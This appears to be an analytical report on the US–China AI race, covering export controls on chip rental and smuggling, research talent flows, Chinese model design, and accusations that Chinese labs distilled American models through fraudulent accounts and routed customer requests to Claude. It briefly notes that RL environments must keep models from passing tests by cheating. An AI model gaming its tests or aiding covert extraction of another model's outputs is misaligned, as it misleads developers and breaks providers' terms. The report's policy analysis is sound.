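Nvidia reacted quickly by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to the Financial Times. The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A Reuters article, reprinted in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites both reports.

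### How much computing power got round the earlier rules

Rental provided about 36% of China's computing power in ChinaTalk's count. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress expects a smaller share, a quarter at the end of 2026 and a third at the end of 2027. If the new rule stopped all rental, China would lose between a quarter and a little over a third of its computing power. The real loss should be smaller, because BIS will probably grant some licences and small rentals remain legal. Reuters also describes the rule as covering data centres outside the United States, which leaves out rentals from American data centres.

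Some Chinese developers would lose more than others. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Both companies are large enough to have other chips in China. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas providers.

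A rule on rental doesn't solve the separate problem of smuggling. The scale of smuggling is very uncertain. Together, estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI range from about 190,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The low end would be a modest addition to China's supply, while the high end would rival all the AI chips that Chinese factories have made.

The chips that companies use are sometimes better evidence than the totals, but how the companies got them is often unclear. Singh reported that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, some may have rented the chips abroad, which was not clearly illegal at the time, and others may have used smuggled ones.

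### Two late models

On 26 November Reuters reported that two leading Chinese models could be released well behind schedule. Its only sources for the causes and the new dates were unnamed people.

Two people said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can explain little of the delay so far, because it had been in force for only a week and existing operators have until February. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's planned size.

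Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, a person with knowledge of its operations said. That person estimated that Kimi K4 could then slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due in about January 2027.

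Moonshot may avoid part of this delay. It is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, according to the same report. The control on data centres applies worldwide, so it would also cover computing power rented in Europe, but BIS might license some of it.

If Kimi K4 came out six months late and the delay did not improve it, Moonshot's lag would be six months longer than planned. China's lag would grow by the same amount only if no other Chinese developer released a comparable model first. DeepSeek might do so with V5.

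### Restrictions on access to American models

The AI Diffusion Rule also included a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Holland & Knight. Even if enforced, a control on weights wouldn't stop foreigners from using a model over the internet.

The government acted more directly in June 2026, when it had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn and foreign customers lost access to them. The Fable line returned in early September, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1.

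The withdrawal probably did little to slow Chinese developers. Anthropic had already barred them, and it says Chinese laboratories used thousands of fraudulent accounts to gain access anyway. Moonshot must also have done most of its work on Kimi K3 before June. The episode did not settle American policy either. In late July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) listed how tightly to control access to frontier models among the questions Washington still had to answer.

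### Whether the controls preserved the American lead

Anthropic argues that export controls have held back Chinese AI laboratories. It points out that these laboratories have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, and that their executives name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. It predicts that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off chip smuggling, Chinese use of overseas data centres, and distillation of American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would benefit from tighter controls, so its forecast deserves some caution. But Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, said much the same about chips in 2024, and he had no reason to make American policy look effective.

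Critics reply that the controls have pushed China to become more efficient and to build its own chips. Both effects are plausible, but the gain in efficiency would have to be large to make up for the lost chips. Suppose controls cut a developer's training compute in half, and the shortage led its researchers to methods that were 1.5 times as efficient. Its effective compute would be:

0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75

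The developer would still be a quarter worse off than if it had kept its old methods and all its chips. To make up for the lost chips, it would need to double its efficiency with methods it would not have found otherwise. Anthropic adds that finding better methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to test them.

The argument that the controls help Chinese chipmakers is stronger, although most of the benefit would come later. Beijing was already investing heavily in chipmaking before 2022, as Anthropic notes, but the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Chan told VOA that he expects the gap between the two countries' models to widen in the near term, while China becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Huawei's output trails Nvidia's by so much that the benefit to China is unlikely to outweigh the loss of American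 chips before 2030.

The lag between Chinese and American models cannot settle the dispute over the controls, because the figures that make them look like a failure are unreliable. Chow reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the first controls came out, but that was an informal guess. After Kimi K3's launch, people in Washington spoke of a lead of only weeks, but that reflected the excitement of launch week, when Epoch's data put the lag at 4.4 months.

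Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not show how long it would have been without controls. Epoch's average of seven months is equally consistent with the controls having added five months to a natural lag of two and with their having added nothing. American companies also sped up their own progress in these years, and distillation helped Chinese companies keep up. Comparing the lag just before and after each rule does not help much either, because stockpiles and rental could delay a rule's effects by years.

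Prices and rationing are better evidence. If the controls had no effect, Chinese companies would not have faced such steep price increases for Nvidia chips or had to turn away paying customers. DeepSeek would also have had less reason to attempt a training run on Ascend chips. The controls have therefore very likely made the Chinese lag longer than it would have been, though by how many months is unknown.

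The November rule may allow a better estimate, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend on overseas data centres more than their Chinese rivals do. If BIS refuses most licences and those two companies fall behind DeepSeek during 2027, the gap would be a rough measure of how much rented chips had helped them. Safeguards against distillation would make the comparison less reliable, because they may slow some of these developers more than others.

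## Researchers and research culture

China has plenty of AI researchers, although its developers are short of chips. In 2025, 41% of a large sample of authors at a leading AI conference worked in China and 34% worked in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% three years earlier. American companies still keep most of the Chinese researchers they hire, and they probably pay more than Chinese companies do. Some people argue that Chinese research culture favours imitation, but this is harder to test because a laboratory with few chips has good reason to be cautious whatever its culture.

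### Where top researchers study and work

Most counts of top AI researchers are based on who publishes at NeurIPS, a very selective machine-learning conference. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines 40% of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. It treats the country where a researcher took a first degree as the country of origin.

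| Share of sampled authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Took a first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |

Chinese graduates working in China made up about 39% (57% × 69%) of the 2025 sample, nearly all of the 41% who worked there. China has offered foreign researchers special visas and grants, but few have come, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*.

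Ma and Yang also give a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China in 2025. These numbers are easy to mistake for people who moved that year. They seem instead to compare how many researchers in the sample work in a country with how many took a first degree there. With the sample of 10,280 authors that InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reported, the American figure should be about:

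10,280 × (34.2% − 13%) ≈ 2,180

This method doesn't identify researchers who went abroad and returned. Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China, where he founded Moonshot AI in 2023. It would count him as a Chinese graduate working in China, just like someone who never left.

Conference authors are also an imperfect stand-in for the people who build frontier models. They include many students and professors, and they leave out engineers whose employers keep their work secret. Peking University has replaced Google as the top institution in the ranking, but it does not make a leading model. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* reported that 47% of China's top AI researchers are still students, compared with 30% in Western countries, according to the data company Digital Science. Many of these students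 have not yet chosen an employer.

### Who stays in America and who goes home

The best-known evidence that Chinese researchers stay in the United States is Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). They started from an older sample of 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors, 100 of whom had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

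The result covers people who had already settled in the United States by 2019, so it is weak evidence about younger researchers. Returning may have become more common. In The Economist's analysis of NeurIPS authors, summarised by VnEconomy, the share of Chinese researchers who came back after going abroad rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The few of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers who went back included Yang and another startup founder, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors.

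Qian puts the Chinese share of top AI researchers in the United States at 35.7% in 2025. The Economist's analysis comes closest to this, at about 35%. Ma and Yang report only that the share rose four percentage points after 2022. Their 2025 figure would be 42% if they started from the Paulson Institute's 38% for 2022, which is cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Whether the share is 35% or 42%, American AI research depends heavily on people who studied in China.

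*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of 201 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. More than half had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year, and most of the 49 had returned to China.

Johnston and Zegart updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after DeepSeek had published two more major papers. The number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 53.5% had been only at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

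The two studies don't conflict, because they chose their samples differently. Sheehan and Zhuang picked people in 2019 and checked where they went. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had written papers for DeepSeek, so a Chinese researcher who stayed at Google could not appear in their sample. Most of DeepSeek's American-trained authors would be in China even if nearly all Chinese researchers in the United States stayed.

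The Hoover study is better evidence that a company can build strong models with a mostly home-trained staff. The true share may be higher than 53.5%. The original study lists DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which suggests that some database entries mix up people with the same name. Such errors would make some researchers appear to have worked abroad when they had not.

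### Headcount and pay

At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, according to Qian. The gap between their research teams is probably much smaller, because a company with Anthropic's revenue also needs salespeople, lawyers and customer support. DeepSeek's V3 paper credited 197 people, 148 of them in research and engineering. OpenAI listed 265 authors on the report for its o1 model. OpenAI and DeepSeek may use different rules for crediting people, but their counts differ by far less than a factor of twenty.

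Qian says that leading Chinese laboratories pay researchers roughly one-eighth as much as American ones do, but Ma told an interviewer that Chinese pay had come fairly close to Silicon Valley's. They may be describing different people, since a Chinese company could match American offers for a few stars and still pay most of its researchers far less. The highest American offers are also hard to match. Some are in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, as the AI researcher Toby Walsh noted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

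Qian argues that, besides money, American laboratories offer researchers more computing power for experiments and an inside view of the newest models. But gifted researchers in China no longer have to emigrate to work on a leading model. Chinese companies have recruited at NeurIPS, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, where he is chief AI scientist.

### American visas and Chinese travel permits

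American policy has made it harder for Chinese students to come to the United States. In 2018 the government began restricting some student visas, and long renewal delays left many unsure whether they could finish their degrees. A 2020 order barred certain graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. Several prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed but still spread fear. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the American government.

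Ma and Yang think visa limits and job growth in China are likely reasons more Chinese graduates now stay there. The United States still benefits from a much larger pool of Chinese graduates. The share of authors in the sample with Chinese degrees grew so much that those working outside China fell only from about 20% of the sample in 2022 to 18% in 2025.

The recent visa limits and cuts to research funding will take years to show up in these counts, because most of the 2025 authors chose where to study well before them. A student who can't get a visa in 2026 might otherwise have finished a doctorate in about 2031, so the main damage to American laboratories would come after that.

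China is limiting movement in the other direction. Since early 2026, some founders, executives and researchers at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times). Officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. By September the government had extended the requirement to some executives' spouses and children, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (Bloomberg, in The Business Times, 2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities ban people from leaving the country if they threaten its industrial or technological security.

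These limits should help Chinese companies keep their current staff. They could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, which Walsh suggested might now be a "one way" journey. Some ambitious engineers may leave China earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important.

### How culture could affect a model

"Research culture" can mean several things, and each would affect models differently:

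| Feature of a laboratory | Likely effect on its models |
|---|---|
| Freedom to try uncertain ideas | A better chance of finding a new method, but more computing power spent on failures |
| Tolerance of failure | Larger changes to a design, and earlier reports of what went wrong |
| Open publication | Faster improvement across the field, but a shorter lead for the inventor |
| Competition between teams | More approaches tried, but fewer chips and people for each |
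| Pressure to ship | Quicker releases and more small improvements, but less time for new designs |

Pressure to release models quickly is the easiest to observe. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Z.ai also built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it entirely through post-training, which is quicker than training a new base model. But xAI, an American company, releases models at a pace closer to that of the Chinese laboratories, so fast releases aren't unique to China.

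The leading companies of the two countries clearly differ in how openly they publish. DeepSeek's papers let every other Chinese laboratory learn from its experiments without repeating them, which is valuable when chips are scarce. American companies can read the same papers, so openness does more to help China keep up than to help it get ahead.

How much failure a lab tolerates depends partly on who funds it. Liang could finance years of research at DeepSeek from his hedge fund, whereas Z.ai has to worry about its share price. Such differences are a good reason to be wary of claims about a single Chinese research culture.

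### Whether Chinese laboratories follow or originate

Some of the strongest statements that China follows the United States in AI research come from Chinese researchers. In his July 2024 interview, Liang said the real gap between the two countries was between originality and imitation, not one or two years. He thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people to innovate. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Yao said too few people in China were willing to attempt the riskiest research, partly for cultural reasons. Both men run research teams and know the field well, but they were also urging colleagues to be bolder, so they may have stressed the weakness.

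Chinese researchers have also done plenty of original work, however. An Alibaba researcher on the Qwen team led one of the top papers at NeurIPS 2025. Z.ai's founders at Tsinghua released their first GLM model in March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT, so they were not simply reacting to its success. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, a student opinion piece, points out that American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021 at ICLR, another leading conference, and that the numbers were almost equal in 2025.

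Overall counts of research give China an even larger lead. Business Today summarised the figures in Stanford's AI Index 2026:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Share of citations to AI papers | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

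The United States does better on measures closer to the frontier. Its share of citations is 1.66 times its share of papers, compared with 1.16 times for China, so the average American paper received about 40% more citations than the average Chinese paper. But even among the 100 most cited papers, the American lead shrank from 31 papers in 2021 to five in 2024.

Citations are some evidence of originality because they show which published ideas other researchers use. They don't cover methods that companies keep secret, which may include the most valuable ones, and they also depend on a researcher's age and field. Zegart and Johnston argue that many of DeepSeek's authors were more established than OpenAI's o1 team, but the evidence is mixed. The typical DeepSeek author had 249 citations and the typical o1 author had 338, while the 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median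 of 501.

Patents are even weaker evidence of who will build the best model, because China is far ahead in patents but not in models. A patent shows that an office accepted a claim to an invention, which may have nothing to do with language models. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research note, reports that fewer than 10% of Chinese patent applications are filed abroad, so most face only Chinese reviewers.

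### Caution or too few chips

Suppose a new training method has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one of several such ideas succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)^number of ideas tested

If each idea independently has a 10% chance of working, a laboratory with enough chips to test 20 ideas has an 88% chance of at least one success, compared with 19% for a laboratory that can test only two. It would make sense for the second laboratory to use its chips on a safer improvement, even if its researchers were just as adventurous. Qian says the chip shortage makes researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to experiment. Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on Qwen, told the same January conference that OpenAI devoted a huge amount of computing power to next-generation research, while his team used most of its computing power to meet demand.

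China's many capable labs could make up for some of this. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) names 13 Chinese companies with their own families of models, as well as newer entrants such as Xiaomi and Meituan. He argues that with this many competitors, China can stay near the frontier even if one or two fail. If each of the 13 tested two different ideas, the chance of at least one success would rise to 94%. In practice, many would test the same ideas, and perhaps none would have enough chips for a method that works only at very large scale.

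The habits of individual researchers are unlikely to explain any lack of original work at Chinese AI companies. Researchers who move between countries help separate the effects of culture from those of compute. If an education in China made people cautious, Chinese graduates would struggle to do original work in American laboratories too. But American companies compete to hire them, and they made up half of the staff at Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, according to The Economist. The way Chinese companies are managed could still matter.

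Comparisons within China suggest that management, and not only access to chips, affects which companies take risks. DeepSeek was bolder than ByteDance and Alibaba, although both can spend far more on computing than DeepSeek could when it made its name. Liang credited the way he ran the company. He said in 2024 that any researcher with an idea could use DeepSeek's training chips without asking for approval.

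A better test would be to follow one laboratory as its chip supply changes. If Moonshot loses its overseas computing power and drops its riskier projects, scarcity is the more likely cause of its caution. If a Chinese developer gets many more chips and still makes only small improvements to existing methods, culture or management becomes the better explanation. Outsiders would need to know how each company divides its chips between new ideas, routine improvements and customers, which companies rarely publish.

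## Invention, imitation and distillation

Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the American leaders with far less training compute, perhaps a sixteenth as much. They design models that need fewer calculations, adopt ideas others have published, and buy specialised training data. According to American companies and security agencies, they also train on the answers of American models without permission. These methods reduce the resources needed to match existing models, but no Chinese model has yet taken the lead.

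### Running a small part of a large model

In a conventional language model, every token passes through all the parameters. DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3 divide most of their parameters into groups called experts, a design known as a mixture of experts. A router scores the experts for each token and activates only the few with the highest scores. The total number of parameters affects how much the model can store, while the cost of training depends on the number active for each token.

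| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

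The compute figures are based on six operations per active parameter per token, except for Kimi K3's, which is Cunningham's estimate. The model sizes and token counts come from the developers' technical reports, including *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025).

If V4 Pro used all its parameters for every token, the same training would take 33 times as much compute. The real saving is smaller, because such a model would also be more capable. A fairer comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, which used all its parameters for every token and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3's base model beat it on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. Better data and other changes also helped, so using fewer parameters per token explains only part of the difference.

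The famous training cost of $5.6 million comes from the same report. DeepSeek multiplied 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final run and leaves out the earlier research and experiments.

Google researchers had applied this design to language models by 2017. DeepSeek later made the experts smaller and more numerous, added a few that every token uses, and found a better way to spread tokens evenly among the rest. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle.

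A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic a model needs but not the memory, since the chips must hold every expert in case the router picks it. Kimi K3 stores each parameter in four bits, so its parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about ten Ascend 950DTs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on linked groups of at least 64 chips. The memory requirement is a burden for Chinese companies, which are short of fast memory.

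### Cheaper attention for long texts

A model also has to relate each new token to the earlier ones. It does this through attention, which normally compares the new token with an entry stored for every earlier token. Doubling the length of a text therefore doubles this work for each new token and roughly quadruples it for the whole text. The stored entries, called the cache, also take up memory.

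Some of V4's layers merge every few cache entries into one and use only the merged entries that look most relevant. Others merge many more entries at a time and use all the results. On a million-token text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much compute per new token and 10% as much cache memory as DeepSeek's earlier V3.2.

More efficient attention helps much less with short questions than with long texts. AI agents that work for hours on a large software project produce very long texts, and so does reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Moonshot has its own more efficient form of attention and says it helps the company offer Kimi K3 at a low price.

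These savings are relative to DeepSeek's older model. American developers keep most of their designs secret, so outsiders can't tell whether V4's attention mechanism is better than theirs. The savings also haven't ended DeepSeek's chip shortage, as the November limits on its chatbot showed.

### Rewards from answers that a program can check

R1's main contribution was to post-training. OpenAI's o1 had shown in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, but OpenAI didn't publish the method. DeepSeek published one four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The training program has the model attempt each mathematics or programming problem several times, checks the answers automatically, and compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

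advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

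Older methods often trained a second large model to judge how well the first was doing. Comparing attempts within a group makes the second model unnecessary, and nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained this way, went from solving about 16% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition to more than 70%.

DeepSeek also had the advantage of going second. Once o1 was public, DeepSeek knew that the approach could work and was worth using its scarce chips on, whereas OpenAI had to bet on it without knowing that.

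### Published ideas and the falling cost of a capability

Developers in both countries build on each other's papers. For example, Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Moonshot modified it to keep large runs stable and trained Kimi K2 with it on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error. DeepSeek then used Muon for V4.

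Many such improvements together reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14. The yearly gain in efficiency is then:

yearly gain = 2^(12 ÷ months to halve)

This comes to 2.8 times a year for a period of eight months, 5.3 times for five months and 1.8 times for 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four times a year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). The estimates differ so much partly because developers rarely train old and new designs under the same conditions.

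Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which it released a year earlier. That is close to the central estimate of the annual gain for the whole field. If both figures are right, Moonshot has improved at about the same rate as the field.

Kimi K3 also took about eight times as much compute as Kimi K2. That figure depends on Cunningham's assumption about the number of tokens, but K3 would have needed more than three times the compute even if it had used no more data than K2. The extra compute therefore contributed more to K3 than better methods did.

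*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs don't necessarily help a follower overtake the leader. Greater efficiency lets developers with less compute reach a given capability, but it also lets every developer get more from the compute it has. The developers with the most compute are therefore still likely to discover new capabilities first.

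For example, suppose a capability takes 1,000 units of compute, the leader has 1,600 units and the follower has 100. If efficiency improves tenfold for both, the follower can reach that capability. But the leader still has 16 times as much effective compute as the follower, because its 1,600 units now do the work of 16,000, and that may produce a capability no model has had before.

The argument assumes that the leader can use the same improvements, which is fair for the methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish. Chinese companies are less able to use American improvements, because American companies keep many of their methods secret.

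### Training data that companies can buy

Qian argues that China's large population and extensive surveillance don't give its developers a data advantage, because developers in both countries pretrain on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat keep their material away from outside developers.

Post-training, which needs more specialised data, has become more important. According to SemiAnalysis estimates cited by Qian, its share of the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic is projected to rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share is projected to fall from 67% to 7%.

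Much of this data comes as reinforcement-learning environments. An environment might contain a copy of a software project with a known bug, tools for editing the code, and tests that show whether the model has fixed the bug. Someone has to design thousands of these, make sure the tests are sound, and prevent the model from passing them by cheating.

Chinese developers can buy some of that work. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that American data companies are helping this business grow in China. Chinese laboratories may therefore be training in many of the same environments as their American rivals. Lambert says the size of the market is still very uncertain.

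A developer that buys an environment doesn't have to build it, but still needs the compute to run a model through it many times. Z.ai credited the improvement in GLM-5.3 to more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. A company with money but few chips would still struggle to copy that approach.

### What a model learns from another model's answers

Distillation provides training examples too, but a stronger model writes them. The internet contains plenty of finished computer code and much less about how a good engineer read the files, tried a wrong fix and noticed the mistake. A strong model's answers can show those steps. The training program treats each answer as text to imitate and adjusts the student to reduce:

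loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student assigns to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ to the second, and so on. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write the same answer.

A developer that distils its own model can teach the student more with each token, because it has the teacher's probability for every possible next token. DeepSeek did this for V4. It trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, had a single student model write its own attempts, and trained the student to bring its probabilities closer to the specialists'.

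Distillation with permission is routine. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper, an example the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) gave in Senate testimony. In October 2024, OpenAI encouraged developers to distil its leading models through its paid service, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026). The current dispute is about copying a rival's model in violation of the rival's terms.

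Distillation helps post-training more than pretraining because post-training can work with far fewer examples. In the R1 report, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The model then solved 73% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a math competition. When DeepSeek instead used large-scale reinforcement learning on the same base model, it solved only 47%. For a small model, distillation worked better than reinforcement learning and took less compute.

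Pretraining has to give a model broad knowledge of language and the world, which takes tens of trillions of tokens. Generating that much text with somebody else's best model would be very expensive and hard to hide.

### The accusations and the denials

In early 2025, after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In February 2026, it told a House committee that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were doing this with "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. OpenAI has also accused people associated with Moonshot of distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026).

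In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher numbers. They add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover periods of different lengths:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
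| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors, and MiniMax of collecting such transcripts for training.

The total counts exchanges with Claude, not training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of them for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude as a research assistant to help build its training infrastructure and study model designs, which could help with pretraining in a way that copying answers can't.

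On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

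Beijing called the accusations unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot had already denied in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, and credited original changes to the model's architecture, The Business Times reported. The accusations and Moonshot's denial could both be partly true, because a company can design a more efficient model and then post-train it on a rival's answers.

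Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the allegations were still contested. Anthropic can more easily see who used Claude than what they did with the answers. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has asked for laws against the practice.

### How much distillation contributes

The numbers suggest a large effect on post-training and a small one on pretraining. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is an invented figure, 190 million exchanges would come to:

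190 million × 2,000 = 0.38 trillion tokens

All the accused companies together would then have collected about 1% of the tokens that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro. But DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen needed only 800,000 examples, which is less than half a percent of the 190 million exchanges. Even if most of the exchanges were useless for training, the rest could be enough to improve a model.

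Lambert doesn't think distillation is the main reason Chinese models keep up. He points out that a company can't distil reinforcement-learning environments, the systems that run them or the skill of combining them. He considers Z.ai very good at post-training and gives more weight to how quickly Chinese companies release their finished models.

Others think distillation matters more. The online journal Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid investing in their own data. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distilled products can appear to match the originals on select benchmarks. That would fit Chinese models' weak results on CAISI's private tests, though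 tuning to public benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

The dates also limit how much distillation can explain. The 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot took place from May to July 2026, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Most of them probably came too late to affect more than the last stages of its training, and some came after its release. Moonshot may have used earlier exchanges, but the February total for three companies was much smaller.

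American countermeasures are starting to provide a better test of how much distillation helps Chinese companies. Anthropic bans accounts that it links to distillation, blocks suspicious requests and makes some users prove their identity. It also has Claude summarize its reasoning instead of showing the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. Such safeguards were reportedly one reason Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was delayed, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that they have slowed Moonshot too. If both reports are right, distillation was saving these companies a lot of work.

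But the safeguards may only lead Chinese developers to copy other companies' models. The same person said Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. Anthropic reports that Z.ai stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills and switched to models it considered less well protected. One company's safeguards will achieve little while a rival's model is nearly as good and easier to copy.

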